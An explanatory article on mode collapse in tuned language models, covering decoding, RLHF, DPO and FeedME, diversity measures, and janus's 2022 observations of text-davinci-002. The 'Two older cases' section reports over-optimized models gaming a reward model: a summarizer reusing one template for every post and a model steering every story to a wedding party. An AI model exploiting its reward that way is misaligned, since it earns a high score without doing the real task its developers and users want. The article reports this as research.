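# Loss of output variety in tuned language models: the 2022 text-davinci-002 reports and later measurements

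## How models are sampled and tuned, and how variety is measured

A language model shows mode collapse when its outputs concentrate on a few responses although many others would be acceptable. If asked for a joke a hundred times, such a model may give the same one most of the time. Most reports concern models that a developer has trained further, after the initial training on text, to follow instructions and give answers that people like. One early report was a November 2022 post on the forum LessWrong about OpenAI's text-davinci-002. The effect is easy to miss because a single answer can be excellent even if the model never gives a different one. The writer Gwern argues in the essay *Generative AI mode collapse* that readers see the gain in quality at once but can see the loss of variety only across many outputs.

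### How text comes out of a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how the model generates text. The model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, based on the text so far. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a program called the decoder draws one token at random according to those probabilities. That token is added to the text, and the process repeats. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible 20-token continuations. How varied a model's output is depends on the probabilities it assigns to them.

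Temperature is a setting of the decoder that makes those probabilities more or less even. If token *i* has score *u*ᵢ, its probability at temperature *T* is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

At *T* = 1 the decoder uses the model's own probabilities. Lower values favour the most likely tokens, and higher values bring the probabilities closer together. The formula is undefined at *T* = 0, so programs usually take the top-scoring token every time. Holtzman and colleagues note in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) that a lower temperature improves quality but reduces diversity. Many decoders also apply top-p sampling, which restricts each draw to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.

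Entropy puts a number on how open the draw is: $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, in bits. It is 0 when one token has all the probability, and largest when all tokens are equally likely. Raising 2 to the power *H* gives an effective number of options, meaning the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0:

| Temperature | Probabilities | Entropy (bits) | Effective number of options |
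|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 1.20 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 | 1.47 | 2.8 |

The order of the tokens is the same in every row. Temperature changes only how often the decoder departs from the favourite.

### From base model to tuned model

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, usually from a very large collection of web pages, books and code. It continues whatever document it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer, more questions, or a reply in the style of an angry forum user. Everything a developer does to the model after this initial training is called post-training.

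Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training to imitate example responses. The developer collects prompts with good responses, and the training raises the probability the model assigns to each token of those responses. The examples can come from people or from other models. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, for example, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) tested an instruction-following model whose SFT examples were all outputs of OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

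Preference tuning uses judgments of which response is better. Its older form requires a reward model. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and the developer trains a copy of a language model to output a single number for each response, with a higher number for the one people preferred. The reward model scores each response separately, so the score is the same even if the language model has already given that response fifteen times.

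Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to score well. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring responses likelier. Left alone, this can drive the model towards odd text that happens to please the reward model, so developers subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving the output probabilities away from those of a reference model (usually the SFT model). For a prompt *x* and a response *y*, the quantity to maximise is

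$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

where *r* is the reward model's score, π the model in training and π_ref the reference. The KL divergence is the average, over the responses π gives, of $\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x))$. Kirk and colleagues set β to 0.05.

The penalty discourages strange text much more than it discourages dropping acceptable alternatives, as the toy vocabulary shows. Suppose the reference model has the probabilities in the middle row of the table. A tuned model that always picks the most likely token has a divergence of log(1/0.665), about 0.41 with natural logarithms, which reduces the reward by 0.02 at β = 0.05. A tuned model that always picks a token with a reference probability of 0.001 has a divergence of 6.9, which reduces the reward by 0.35. These reductions add up over the tokens of a response.

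Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. The RLHF objective has an exact mathematical solution, and DPO uses it to train directly on pairs of a preferred response *y*⁺ and a rejected response *y*⁻. The training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right)$$

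where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In words, the preferred response should gain probability relative to the rejected one, with both gains counted from the reference model.

Developers combine these methods. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of open models. The main Olmo 3 versions went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning that rewards results a program can check, such as correct answers to math problems.

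### Four measures of variety

Every measure below takes a set of texts and returns one number. Kirk and colleagues measured variety with n-grams, embeddings and entailment, and Karouzos and colleagues added the Vendi score.

**Distinct n-grams.** An n-gram is a run of *n* tokens. The simplest measure divides the number of different n-grams in a set of outputs by the total number, which penalises long outputs because any long text repeats itself. The adjusted version divides instead by the number of different n-grams to expect from *T* random draws out of a vocabulary of size *V* (*T* here is a count, not a temperature):

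$$\mathrm{EAD}_n = \frac{U}{V\left(1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right)}$$

*U* is the number of different n-grams found, and the final score is the average for *n* from 1 to 5. With *V* = 50,000, the adjustment is small, since the expected number of different n-grams is about 990 for 1,000 draws and about 9,060 for 10,000. English prose repeats words like "the" and "and" far more often than random draws would, so the score is probably still somewhat biased against longer texts.

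**Embedding distance.** Sentence-BERT is a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Semantic diversity is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of outputs, so a score near 0 means the outputs have nearly the same meaning.

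**Entailment and contradiction.** A natural language inference (NLI) classifier estimates whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair of outputs, Karouzos and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from that of entailment, average over both directions and all pairs, and subtract the result from 1. Outputs that imply one another score near 0, unrelated outputs score near 1, and a score above 1 means contradiction outweighs entailment on average. On contested questions, a high score can come from a real spread of opinions or from incoherent answers, and the classifier cannot distinguish between them.

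**The Vendi score.** Friedman and Dieng took the idea for *The Vendi Score* (2022) from ecology, where researchers count the effective number of species in a habitat. For *K* outputs, one writes all the pairwise similarities into a *K* × *K* table, divides by *K*, and finds the eigenvalues λᵢ of that matrix. The eigenvalues add up to 1, like probabilities, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

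$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

The Vendi score for *K* outputs is 1 if they are identical and *K* if they have no similarity. Karouzos and colleagues calculate it from Sentence-BERT similarities, so agreement between their Vendi and embedding scores is not independent confirmation.

Sets of outputs with the same average pairwise distance can have different Vendi scores. If ten outputs form two groups of five, identical within each group and unrelated across groups, their average pairwise distance is 25/45, or 0.56, and their Vendi score is 2. If ten outputs all differ from one another by 0.56, the average distance is the same but the Vendi score is 6. The average therefore cannot distinguish two repeated answers from ten moderately different ones, a distinction that matters a good deal for mode collapse. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data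 Diversity with Embeddings*, compared 21 embedding-based measures and found several that beat mean pairwise distance, the most popular one. However, their test sets contained 10,000 items each, whereas Kirk's and Karouzos's groups drew 16 outputs per prompt, so the ranking may not carry over.

A diversity score also depends on which outputs are compared. Per-input diversity is how much repeated responses to one prompt differ from each other. Kirk and colleagues measured it by drawing 16 responses to each of 500 prompts, scoring each set of 16 and averaging the 500 scores. Across-input diversity is how much responses to different prompts differ from each other. To measure this, they took one response per prompt and scored the 500 together. A model that always returns the same poem for a given subject, but has a different poem for each subject, has no per-input diversity but may have high across-input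 diversity. A low across-input score is more troubling than a low per-input score because it means the model gives similar responses even when the prompts differ.

### Ten stories that end at a wedding

Token entropy can rate one model as far more varied than another when a reader would say the opposite. Suppose a model writes ten short stories in reply to one prompt. The names, the weather and nearly every phrase differ, but every story is about a courtship and ends at a wedding. If the ending has ten sentences, and the model independently picks one of eight equally likely wordings for each, the wording carries 10 × 3 = 30 bits of entropy, enough for about a billion different texts. The choice of event carries none. A second model picks evenly among a wedding, a funeral, a quarrel and a departure, but always words each of them the same way, so its endings have only 2 bits of entropy.

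Distinct n-grams, like token entropy, indicate high variety here because the phrases differ. Embedding distance indicates low variety. If every pair of stories has a similarity of 0.9, semantic diversity is 0.1 and the Vendi score is about 1.6 out of a possible 10. The NLI score is harder to predict, because "they married in May" and "they married in October" count as a contradiction even though the plot is the same. If the stories shared only the wedding, an embedding of the whole text might barely reflect the repetition, so variety in endings has to be measured on the endings themselves.

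Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, tested this split between form and content on human writing. They asked crowd workers to write five responses to a prompt, as different from one another as possible, and then five rewordings of a single response. In one reworded set, all five answers to a question about what someone had missed mean "not much". For story endings, the best cut-off on distinct n-grams distinguished the two kinds of set with 77 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Sentence-BERT embedding distance reached 90 percent and human raters 95. For replies to online comments, the figures were 67, 79 and 81 percent, in the same order. Embedding distance is clearly the better measure of variety in meaning, though it is imperfect.

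Tuned models show the same pattern. Karouzos and colleagues gave fiction prompts to the Olmo 3 base model and to the version tuned to reason before it answers. The tuned version had a higher n-gram score (0.80, up from 0.23), which by itself would suggest more variety, but its semantic diversity was lower (0.20, down from 0.54). Part of the rise in the n-gram score may be due to the base model repeating itself within its stories, which also lowers that score.

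### What a fair comparison must match

A tuned model should be compared with the base model it was made from. Otherwise, differences in size and training text can be mistaken for the effect of tuning. Developers of commercial models often don't release the base model, so the controlled studies use open models.

To compare the variety of a base model and a tuned model, the prompts must get both to do the same task, which identical wording may not achieve. Given "Write a story about a lighthouse", a base model may continue with more homework assignments instead of a story, and those would count as variety. Both models must also produce the same number of responses, partly because a Vendi score cannot exceed that number.

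Temperature affects some measures more than others. When Tevet and Berant varied it in language models from 2019, distinct n-grams tracked the setting more closely than human ratings of diversity did, and they concluded that temperature mostly changes form. Results from the Olmo 3 base model, whose makers recommend a temperature of 1.0, are consistent with this. When Karouzos and colleagues lowered the temperature to 0.6 to match the tuned models, and also changed top-p, the base model's n-gram score fell by 18 percent, its semantic diversity by 11 percent and its NLI score by 3 percent.

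Length is a harder problem because tuning changes it. Kirk and colleagues warn that RLHF models tend to write longer outputs and that most diversity measures vary with length. They saw no meaningful differences in diversity among their instruction-following models, and suspect this was because the measures were designed for outputs of about a sentence. Karouzos and colleagues report that length does not explain their results, citing tasks with answers of similar length but very different diversity. This is only weak evidence about whether length affects comparisons between two models that write at different lengths on the same task.

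Poor output can also score high on variety. A program that printed random words would score near the top on distinct n-grams. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) reports that n-gram measures that judged diversity well on good sentences were less than 40 percent accurate on bad ones. Where answers can be checked, Karouzos and colleagues therefore compute the embedding distance and the Vendi score twice, once on all outputs and once on the correct ones. Their base model got 56 percent of a set of grade-school arithmetic problems right on the first try, so some of its variety consisted of wrong answers, which the tuning was meant to remove.

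## What was observed in text-davinci-002 in 2022

On 8 November 2022 the pseudonymous researcher janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse* on LessWrong. It describes observations of text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, and compares it with davinci, the original GPT-3 base model. The same text appears on the website of Conjecture, the AI alignment startup where janus worked. The original title ended in "due to RLHF", which misstated how OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002. The error, which janus corrected within two weeks, does not affect the outputs reported in the post.

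A few of the findings were already public. The blogger Scott Alexander had described janus's experiments in *Janus' GPT Wrangling* on Astral Codex Ten, and the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) released a reading of it on 20 September.

janus worked through OpenAI's public interface, which could display the probability of each generated token and the likeliest alternatives to it. The post therefore has two kinds of evidence: sets of completions for the same prompt, and the probabilities behind them. The probabilities are worth more. Five similar completions could be luck, whereas a token with a probability of 99 percent will come up about 99 times in 100 draws.

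### "Are bugs real?"

At temperature 1, text-davinci-002 gave very similar answers each time janus asked "Are bugs real?", replying that there was no one answer to the question. When asked "Are AIs real?", it produced almost the same text with the noun changed. The answers were so alike because most tokens had very high probabilities, often above 99 percent.

Small differences between high token probabilities have a large effect over a whole answer. If every token in a 50-token answer has a probability of 99 percent, the model will produce exactly that answer 61 percent of the time. At 90 percent per token, it will do so only 0.5 percent of the time.

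The opening was less certain than the rest. For a similar question, janus found that once the model had started an answer, the probability that it would begin with "There is no" was just over one half. A reader who reran the original question found probabilities of about 36 percent for an opening of that kind, about 38 percent for "Yes", and 12 percent for an answer that said bugs are real. So the model had a few stock answers to this question, which is a narrow range but wider than the post's screenshots suggest. The answer in the screenshots was not the most common one.

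janus called the effect "mode collapse" after a known fault of generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator that can end up producing only a few kinds of picture. The first explanation that came to mind was overfitting. OpenAI's tuning data probably contained many tactful answers to controversial questions, and a question such as "Are bugs real?" might look enough like a controversial one to trigger the same reply. Two further observations made janus doubt that this was the whole story.

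### Random numbers

janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100 and supplied the start of the reply, "Ok, the integer is", so that the next token had to be the number. With davinci the probabilities were fairly even, with 42 slightly ahead. With text-davinci-002, 97 was well ahead of everything else. Ian McKenzie, who ran some of these experiments, plotted the probabilities of all the numbers for both models, and the order of preference in one appeared unrelated to the order in the other.

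Small changes to the prompt usually did not change text-davinci-002's top choice but could reorder the numbers below it. An entirely different prompt often produced a new top choice, usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of roughly 10 to 70 percent. Alexander's Astral Codex Ten article has an earlier example in which 63 had a probability of 36 percent and 66 was the usual runner-up. He notes that the model chose 63 more often than 36 percent of the time. A temperature below 1 would have that effect, but he doesn't give the temperature, only that it was the same for the older model.

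The range from 10 to 70 percent covers very different degrees of collapse. In an even draw, each of the 101 integers would have a probability of about 1 percent. The effective number of options (the measure from the previous section) is 87 if one number has 10 percent and the others share the rest equally, but at most 7 if one number has 70 percent.

janus raised the objection that people are bad at making up random numbers, so a model that imitates a person's answer should favour some numbers too. To test this, janus wrote prompts in which the speaker only reports the result of a fair die, and text-davinci-002 still favoured the highest number. Another user later reran the test with a six-sided die and found a probability above 73 percent for a six, compared with 17 percent for a fair die. This bias is hard to explain as imitation of human habits.

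One prompt did produce a fairly even spread. When janus formatted the text as a session with a Python interpreter, which runs Python code, text-davinci-002's numbers were more even than davinci's but less even than those of code-davinci-002, a related OpenAI model. Putting the same code inside a chat produced a much less even spread. Asking explicitly for a *random* number between 0 and 100, rather than a number in that range, helped both davinci and text-davinci-002 somewhat.

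The Python result is probably the most informative, because it means tuning had not destroyed the model's ability to spread probability over many numbers. Whether the model did so depended on what kind of document the prompt looked like.

### The lawyer who keeps leaving

The other observation came from fiction. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and said that LaMDA had a lawyer. janus tried to get text-davinci-002 to write the lawyer's story as a greentext, a 4chan form in which a narrator called "anon" tells an anecdote in short lines. In nearly every completion, anon left and the story ended. janus complained that the story had hardly begun.

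janus then restarted the generation from a slightly later point in the story. The outcome was essentially the same. What varied was how the Google employee took it: usually "disappointed" or "relieved", and in one completion "crestfallen". This is the pattern of the ten stories that end at a wedding, with some choice of words and almost no choice of event.

janus found this much stranger than the stock answers about bugs. OpenAI's tuning data probably contained few greentexts about chatbots in need of a lawyer, and even fewer that broke off early, so the model could hardly have learned this ending from examples. janus concluded that the narrowing extends to kinds of text unlike those used in tuning. The inference is reasonable, but it depends on a guess about data that OpenAI had not published. The tuning data may instead have taught something more general, such as a habit of finishing promptly,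 which would end a greentext early even if the data contained no greentexts.

janus had written a lot of fiction with base models and describes the difference in terms of possible worlds. A prompt leaves most facts open, such as who is speaking, what happened earlier and what sort of story this is. Each completion from a base model settles those facts differently, and the stories soon become incompatible with one another. text-davinci-002 often gave almost no probability to continuations that were perfectly consistent with the prompt, harmless ones included, and put nearly all of it on one specific outcome. janus thought that this looked more like the behaviour of an agent with a goal than like a simulation of many possible texts, but did not claim to know what the resemblance meant.

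### More than a lower temperature

Several people suggested to janus that tuning had simply lowered the model's effective temperature. It is a natural idea, and it makes a definite prediction. Suppose the tuned model's probabilities are those of the base model at some lower temperature τ. Sampling the tuned model at temperature *T* then gives

$$p_{\text{tuned},T}(i) \propto p_{\text{base}}(i)^{1/(\tau T)}$$

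Setting *T* = 1/τ makes the exponent 1 and restores the base model's variety exactly. For example, if tuning had halved the effective temperature, setting the temperature to 2 would undo the change.

janus tried this on the question about bugs. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference. At 1.9 the completions soon broke down into what janus calls "word salad", but up to the first nonsense word they still followed the line that there is no universal answer. At neither setting did the model produce a range of sensible answers.

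In a toy example of how this can happen, a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The most likely token has a probability of 99 percent, ten sensible alternatives share almost all of the remaining 1 percent, and all the other tokens together have 0.001 percent.

| Temperature | Favourite | Ten sensible alternatives | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 1.4 | 92.7% | 6.7% | 0.6% |
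| 1.9 | 60.2% | 16.0% | 23.8% |

At a temperature of 1.4, the model still picks its most likely token nearly every time. At 1.9, about one token in four is nonsense, so the text becomes incoherent within a few words. The sensible alternatives never become likely picks, because there are so many nonsense tokens that their combined probability grows faster than that of the ten good ones.

As the temperature rose, text-davinci-002 seems to have gone from the stock answer to nonsense with nothing useful in between. A base model that had only had its temperature lowered would first have recovered the variety it normally has at temperature 1, where the text is still coherent, and produced nonsense only at higher settings. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the temperature theory, though janus reports only two settings and one kind of question.

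The random-number results support the same conclusion. Changing the temperature never alters the order of the tokens by probability, so lowering davinci's temperature would have kept 42 as the most likely token and increased its lead.

janus also considered a different repair: cut the probability of any token that is almost certain and share it out among the rest. This might work at particular points, but it fails as a general rule because some tokens ought to be almost certain. After the first half of a long word, only the second half makes sense. A program would have to know which certainties were legitimate, and that requires an understanding of the text. There was some comfort in the lists of alternatives. Most of the likeliest words below the favourite were still reasonable ones, even where their probabilities had shrunk almost to zero, so the tuning did not seem to have mixed good words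 up with bad.

### Attractors

The second argument against the temperature theory is that completions return to certain text patterns after someone alters the text. janus called these patterns "attractors", a term from the mathematics of dynamical systems for a state that a system returns to after a disturbance.

To demonstrate one, janus took the model's temperature-0 answer to a variant of the question about bugs. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token. The answer began with a statement that there was no one answer and ended by leaving it "up to the individual to decide whether or not they believe bugs are real". janus changed one word in the first sentence and let the model continue from there. The new text was worded differently for a while but reached nearly the same conclusion.

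janus next made a larger alteration, inserting "they naively believe mere shadows to be substance" into the second sentence as the reason some people might say that bugs are real. The model continued sensibly from this odd remark and ended with exactly the same sentence as the original. The screenshots on Conjecture's site show five altered completions. The model departed from its original conclusion only in the last, where it said that bugs are probably real. Even there, the tokens had high probabilities, so the model had moved from one narrow range of continuations to another.

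These tests are suggestive but not very demanding. The two alterations that janus describes in words left the opening in place, and an answer that begins by saying there is no one answer is already close to saying that everyone must decide for themselves. A base model given the same opening might well reach the same conclusion. janus reports finding no comparable attractors in the base model, even at low temperatures, but the post includes no test that altered davinci's completions in the same way.

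### Prompts with and without the effect

On some prompts, text-davinci-002's completions differed in meaning, much as a base model's would, though its token probabilities still tended to be higher than davinci's. janus noticed that collapse was more likely when the prompt contained a question or an instruction, the formats that tuning data would mostly contain, or when the model could plausibly copy from the prompt. For example, if a prompt included a summary that the next passage might repeat, text-davinci-002 often repeated it almost verbatim, and davinci did not. Neither pattern explains the greentext, which was not an instruction and whose ending copied nothing from the prompt.

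Examples in the prompt could help counter the collapse. Riley Goodside, known for his prompt experiments, had posted attempts to make GPT-3 describe the shapes of letters and concluded that it had no knowledge of what letters look like. Its descriptions all rearranged the same few parts, such as rectangles and straight or curved lines. janus suspected that text-davinci-002 was the cause and wrote a prompt with several sample descriptions, each of which took a different approach and mentioned only the shapes it needed. With that prompt, the model described letters fairly accurately. Collapse had apparently masked the model's knowledge of letter shapes, so a narrow set of answers can also lead people to underestimate a model's abilities.

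### Two older cases

janus also cites two cases in which OpenAI researchers had trained a language model too hard against a reward model. This is over-optimization. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes its usual course: the score in training keeps rising while performance on the real task eventually falls.

The first case comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI paper that used RLHF, with human choices between pairs of summaries, to train a language model to summarize. An appendix gives samples from an overoptimized version of the model, and nearly all of them follow one template, down to the spelling mistakes. "Postponees" and "negatively effecting" recur, as does the invented word "thoghtwise". One summary asks for help in changing a "dumbass" policy at work. janus was impressed by how well the template fitted almost any request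 for advice on Reddit. This may be why it scored well, since a pattern that suits every post can earn a good reward every time.

The second case is an anecdote that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, told janus about a model that a team there had accidentally over-optimized for positive sentiment. Every completion ended up describing a wedding party, whatever the prompt, apparently because the reward model rated wedding parties above everything else. Usually the story led to the party in a reasonable way, but at least once the model ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding party.

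Dissimilar prompts led text-davinci-002 to different stock endings, whereas every prompt in Christiano's account led to a wedding party. Both models had low per-input diversity, in the previous section's terms, but the wedding-party model had also lost its across-input diversity. janus suggests that a model may first acquire many separate attractors, which merge into one as training against the reward model continues. janus had not observed this merging, and had only two different models, trained for different purposes, with no measurements from the stages in between.

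The anecdote is also weak evidence. janus retells it from memory, warning that it went "something like this", and Alexander's version came from janus, so it is not independent evidence. Christiano said that the team had tested only prompts from a collection of fiction, and that as far as he knew nobody at OpenAI had looked into the behaviour further. janus did make some testable predictions, including that abrupt section breaks would become more common with further optimization and when the prompt offers no short, plausible route to the preferred scene.

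### Hand-picked prompts and a doubtful baseline

janus chose the prompts by hand, often because something odd had already happened with them. The post does not say how many prompts janus tried in total, so nobody can work out from it how common the effect was. For the stories there are only a few completions per prompt, and no diversity score. The random numbers are much firmer, since the interface gave the probabilities directly and the bias appeared under almost every wording janus tried.

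janus acknowledges in a footnote that OpenAI probably didn't make text-davinci-002 from davinci. The more likely base was code-davinci-002, which had more training on text and code, so some of the differences in the post could come from that extra training rather than from tuning. This hardly matters for the random numbers, because janus found that code-davinci-002's predictions were typically very similar to davinci's and also appeared unrelated to text-davinci-002's. The post doesn't include a similar check for the answers about bugs or the greentext.

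Identical prompts also may not have given the two models the same task, since a base model might not answer a bare question. The number prompts largely avoid this problem because they force the next token to be a number.

Taken together, the observations make a strong case that text-davinci-002 was narrow on some prompts. They are much weaker on how general the effect was and on what had caused it. janus's main contribution was a set of claims definite enough for other people to test:

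1. **Narrower output.** Repeated responses to one prompt differ less in the tuned model than in its base model.
2. **More than temperature.** A lower effective temperature does not explain the narrowing, and a higher setting does not undo it.
3. **Unfamiliar prompts.** The narrowing extends to kinds of text unlike those in the tuning data.
4. **Attractors.** The tuned model's completions return to the same pattern after someone alters the text, and the base model's do not.
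5. **New favourites.** The tuned model's preferred answers do not follow the base model's order of preference.
6. **Escape by prompting.** Some prompts, such as an imitation of a Python interpreter or a set of varied examples, avoid the collapse.
7. **RLHF as the cause.** Reinforcement learning from human feedback produces the narrowing, a claim that janus withdrew for text-davinci-002 but kept for the two over-optimized models.

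## How text-davinci-002 was trained, and the 2023 rerun

janus blamed RLHF for text-davinci-002's narrow answers because nearly everyone who discussed the model took it for an RLHF model. The mistake probably began with the name InstructGPT, which OpenAI used for models that it had trained in two different ways.

### One name for two sets of models

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (27 January 2022) introduced InstructGPT and described reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as its core technique. OpenAI used a standard algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), for the reinforcement learning. The company also said that "these InstructGPT models" had become the default on its API, the interface through which developers send prompts to its models.

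OpenAI added in a footnote to that sentence that the models on the API were updated versions, trained on the same human feedback data by a "similar but slightly different" method. It promised to describe the method in a forthcoming publication. Readers who missed the footnote would naturally conclude that text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model on the API, was an RLHF model.

janus published a correction on 19 November 2022, eleven days after the original post. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus reports hearing from several credible sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF for text-davinci-002, and finding the footnote that same day. Readers of the original post were to substitute "mystery method" wherever it gave RLHF as the model's training.

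janus could not remember how the assumption had become a certainty. For months janus had talked to dozens of people about odd behaviour "due to RLHF", and nobody had objected. janus thinks that this silence, from people who seemed likely to know, may have passed for confirmation. The acknowledgements in *Mysteries of mode collapse* do thank people at OpenAI and Anthropic for discussions, though that doesn't mean any of them knew how OpenAI had trained this particular model. The same assumption was common on Twitter and in other LessWrong posts, and janus apologized for helping to spread it.

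The model's behaviour had also made the assumption that it was trained with RLHF more convincing. A base model does best in training when its probabilities match how often each continuation really occurs, so training doesn't push it to put 99 percent probability on one phrasing among many. Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever scores best. The narrow answers therefore looked like evidence of RLHF, which in turn seemed to explain them. This reasoning was circular, and only a document or someone who knew how the model was trained could settle the question.

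People still disagree about how much OpenAI is to blame. A later LessWrong post, *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, calls the episode "a pretty definitive case of lying". Someone replied that OpenAI had not explicitly lied, but that readers had to go through its documentation very carefully to avoid the wrong conclusion. The reply seems to fit the record better, since the footnote was public ten months before janus's correction but gave no hint that the "slightly different" method might involve no reinforcement learning.

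### FeedME

OpenAI named the method soon afterwards in a model index for researchers, a web page that it has since taken down but that survives in an archived copy. In the index, OpenAI gave FeedME as the method for text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 and two smaller models. For text-davinci-003, a newer model that came out after janus's correction, it gave reinforcement learning with PPO against a reward model. FeedME is supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labelers rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. In practice this means:

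1. Labelers write good responses to a set of prompts.
2. Existing models generate more responses.
3. Labelers rate each of these samples for overall quality, with 7 as the top mark.
4. OpenAI discards every sample that scored below 7.
5. OpenAI trains a model to imitate the demonstrations and the surviving samples, token by token.

Human judgment affects training only by determining what goes into the training set. There is no reward model, and the model is never scored on responses it writes during training. Samples rated 6 are excluded just as samples rated 1 are, so neither affects the model. OpenAI's one-sentence definition omits the number of samples, the mix of samples and demonstrations, and how many times the company repeated the procedure.

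### How a rating filter narrows a model

The filter reduces variety when it selects the examples, before the model is trained to imitate them. Perfect imitation should not reduce it further, since the model would be exactly as varied as its examples.

Suppose a model writes stories with five possible endings, each 20 percent of the time. Labelers give the top rating to 30 percent of the stories with ending A, 10 percent of those with ending B, 5 percent each for C and D, and none for E. Out of 1,000 stories, 200 have each ending, and the numbers that survive are 60, 20, 10, 10 and 0. A new model that exactly imitates the 100 survivors will use ending A 60 percent of the time and never use ending E. In general, if *p*(*y*) is the old probability of a response and *q*(*y*) is the chance that it gets the top rating, the new probability is

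$$p'(y) = \frac{p(y)\,q(y)}{\sum_z p(z)\,q(z)}$$

If the new model then writes the stories for a second round, and labelers apply the same standards, the effect compounds:

| Ending | Original share | Chance of top rating | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% | 60% | 85.7% |
| B | 20% | 10% | 20% | 9.5% |
| C | 20% | 5% | 10% | 2.4% |
| D | 20% | 5% | 10% | 2.4% |
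| E | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Effective number of endings** | 5 | | 3.0 | 1.7 |

So training a model to imitate highly rated samples can narrow its outputs without any reinforcement learning. This can happen even if no labeler wants fewer kinds of story, because each labeler judges only a single story. Even among stories with the favourite ending, 70 percent don't get top marks.

Human-written demonstrations can reduce the effect. If they made up half of the training stories, with the five endings equally common among them, ending A would have a 40 percent share after one round and ending E would keep 10 percent.

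The filter and RLHF are closer relatives than their descriptions suggest. For a single prompt, the exact solution of the RLHF objective with a KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

which also takes the old probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that depends on how much people like the response. The two formulas give identical results if the reward is *r*(*y*) = β ln *q*(*y*). What differs is how strong the factor can be. In the example, A gains on B by a factor of 3 because labelers give A the top rating three times as often. With β at 0.05, a reward gap of only 0.055 does the same, and a gap of 0.5 multiplies A's lead by about 22,000. In theory, then, RLHF can narrow a model much further than one round of filtering, though actual training stops well short of the exact solution.

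The filter doesn't easily explain the random numbers, however. If labelers think every number is an equally good answer, then *q* is the same for all of them and cancels out of the formula, so the shares don't change. FeedME could have caused text-davinci-002's preference for 97 only if the samples already favoured 97, or if the training data included so few answers of this kind that the model learned those particular numbers. Both are possible, but OpenAI has not released the data needed to check.

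### Where the samples came from

Someone asked Jan Leike, who co-wrote the InstructGPT announcement, which models had generated the samples. He answered that it was "a mix of previously trained models", with probably very few samples from base models, if any. The exchange appears in the replies to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, along with the hypothesis that, if some of those earlier models were RLHF models with stock answers of their own, FeedME could have copied those answers into text-davinci-002. Reinforcement learning would then be indirectly responsible after all.

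Leike did not say how OpenAI had trained the earlier models. They could have been RLHF models, models tuned only on human writing, or products of earlier rounds of FeedME, in which case the second round in the table would have actually happened. RLHF could therefore still be an indirect cause, but the correction rules out the original explanation, that text-davinci-002 itself was trained with reinforcement learning.

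Another participant in the thread thought RLHF was more likely than fine-tuning to produce attractors. In RLHF, the model trains on its own outputs, so a habit that earns reward becomes more common in the next batch and earns reward again. In fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a fixed set of examples, which its own outputs don't change. The participant also doubted that GPT-3 models could answer the question, because nobody outside OpenAI knew what data had gone into them. A better test would be to train several models by different methods on known data.

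### The March 2023 rerun

The release of text-davinci-003 made a rougher test possible. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, posted on LessWrong on 20 March 2023, reports work done at Conjecture, where janus had also done the original experiments. The post compares OpenAI's code-davinci-002 (the base model), text-davinci-002 (supervised fine-tuning) and text-davinci-003 (RLHF). An earlier version used davinci as the base model, until commenters pointed out that both tuned models came from code-davinci-002. The post defines mode collapse as a large rise in the model's confidence and a fall in the entropy of its outputs.

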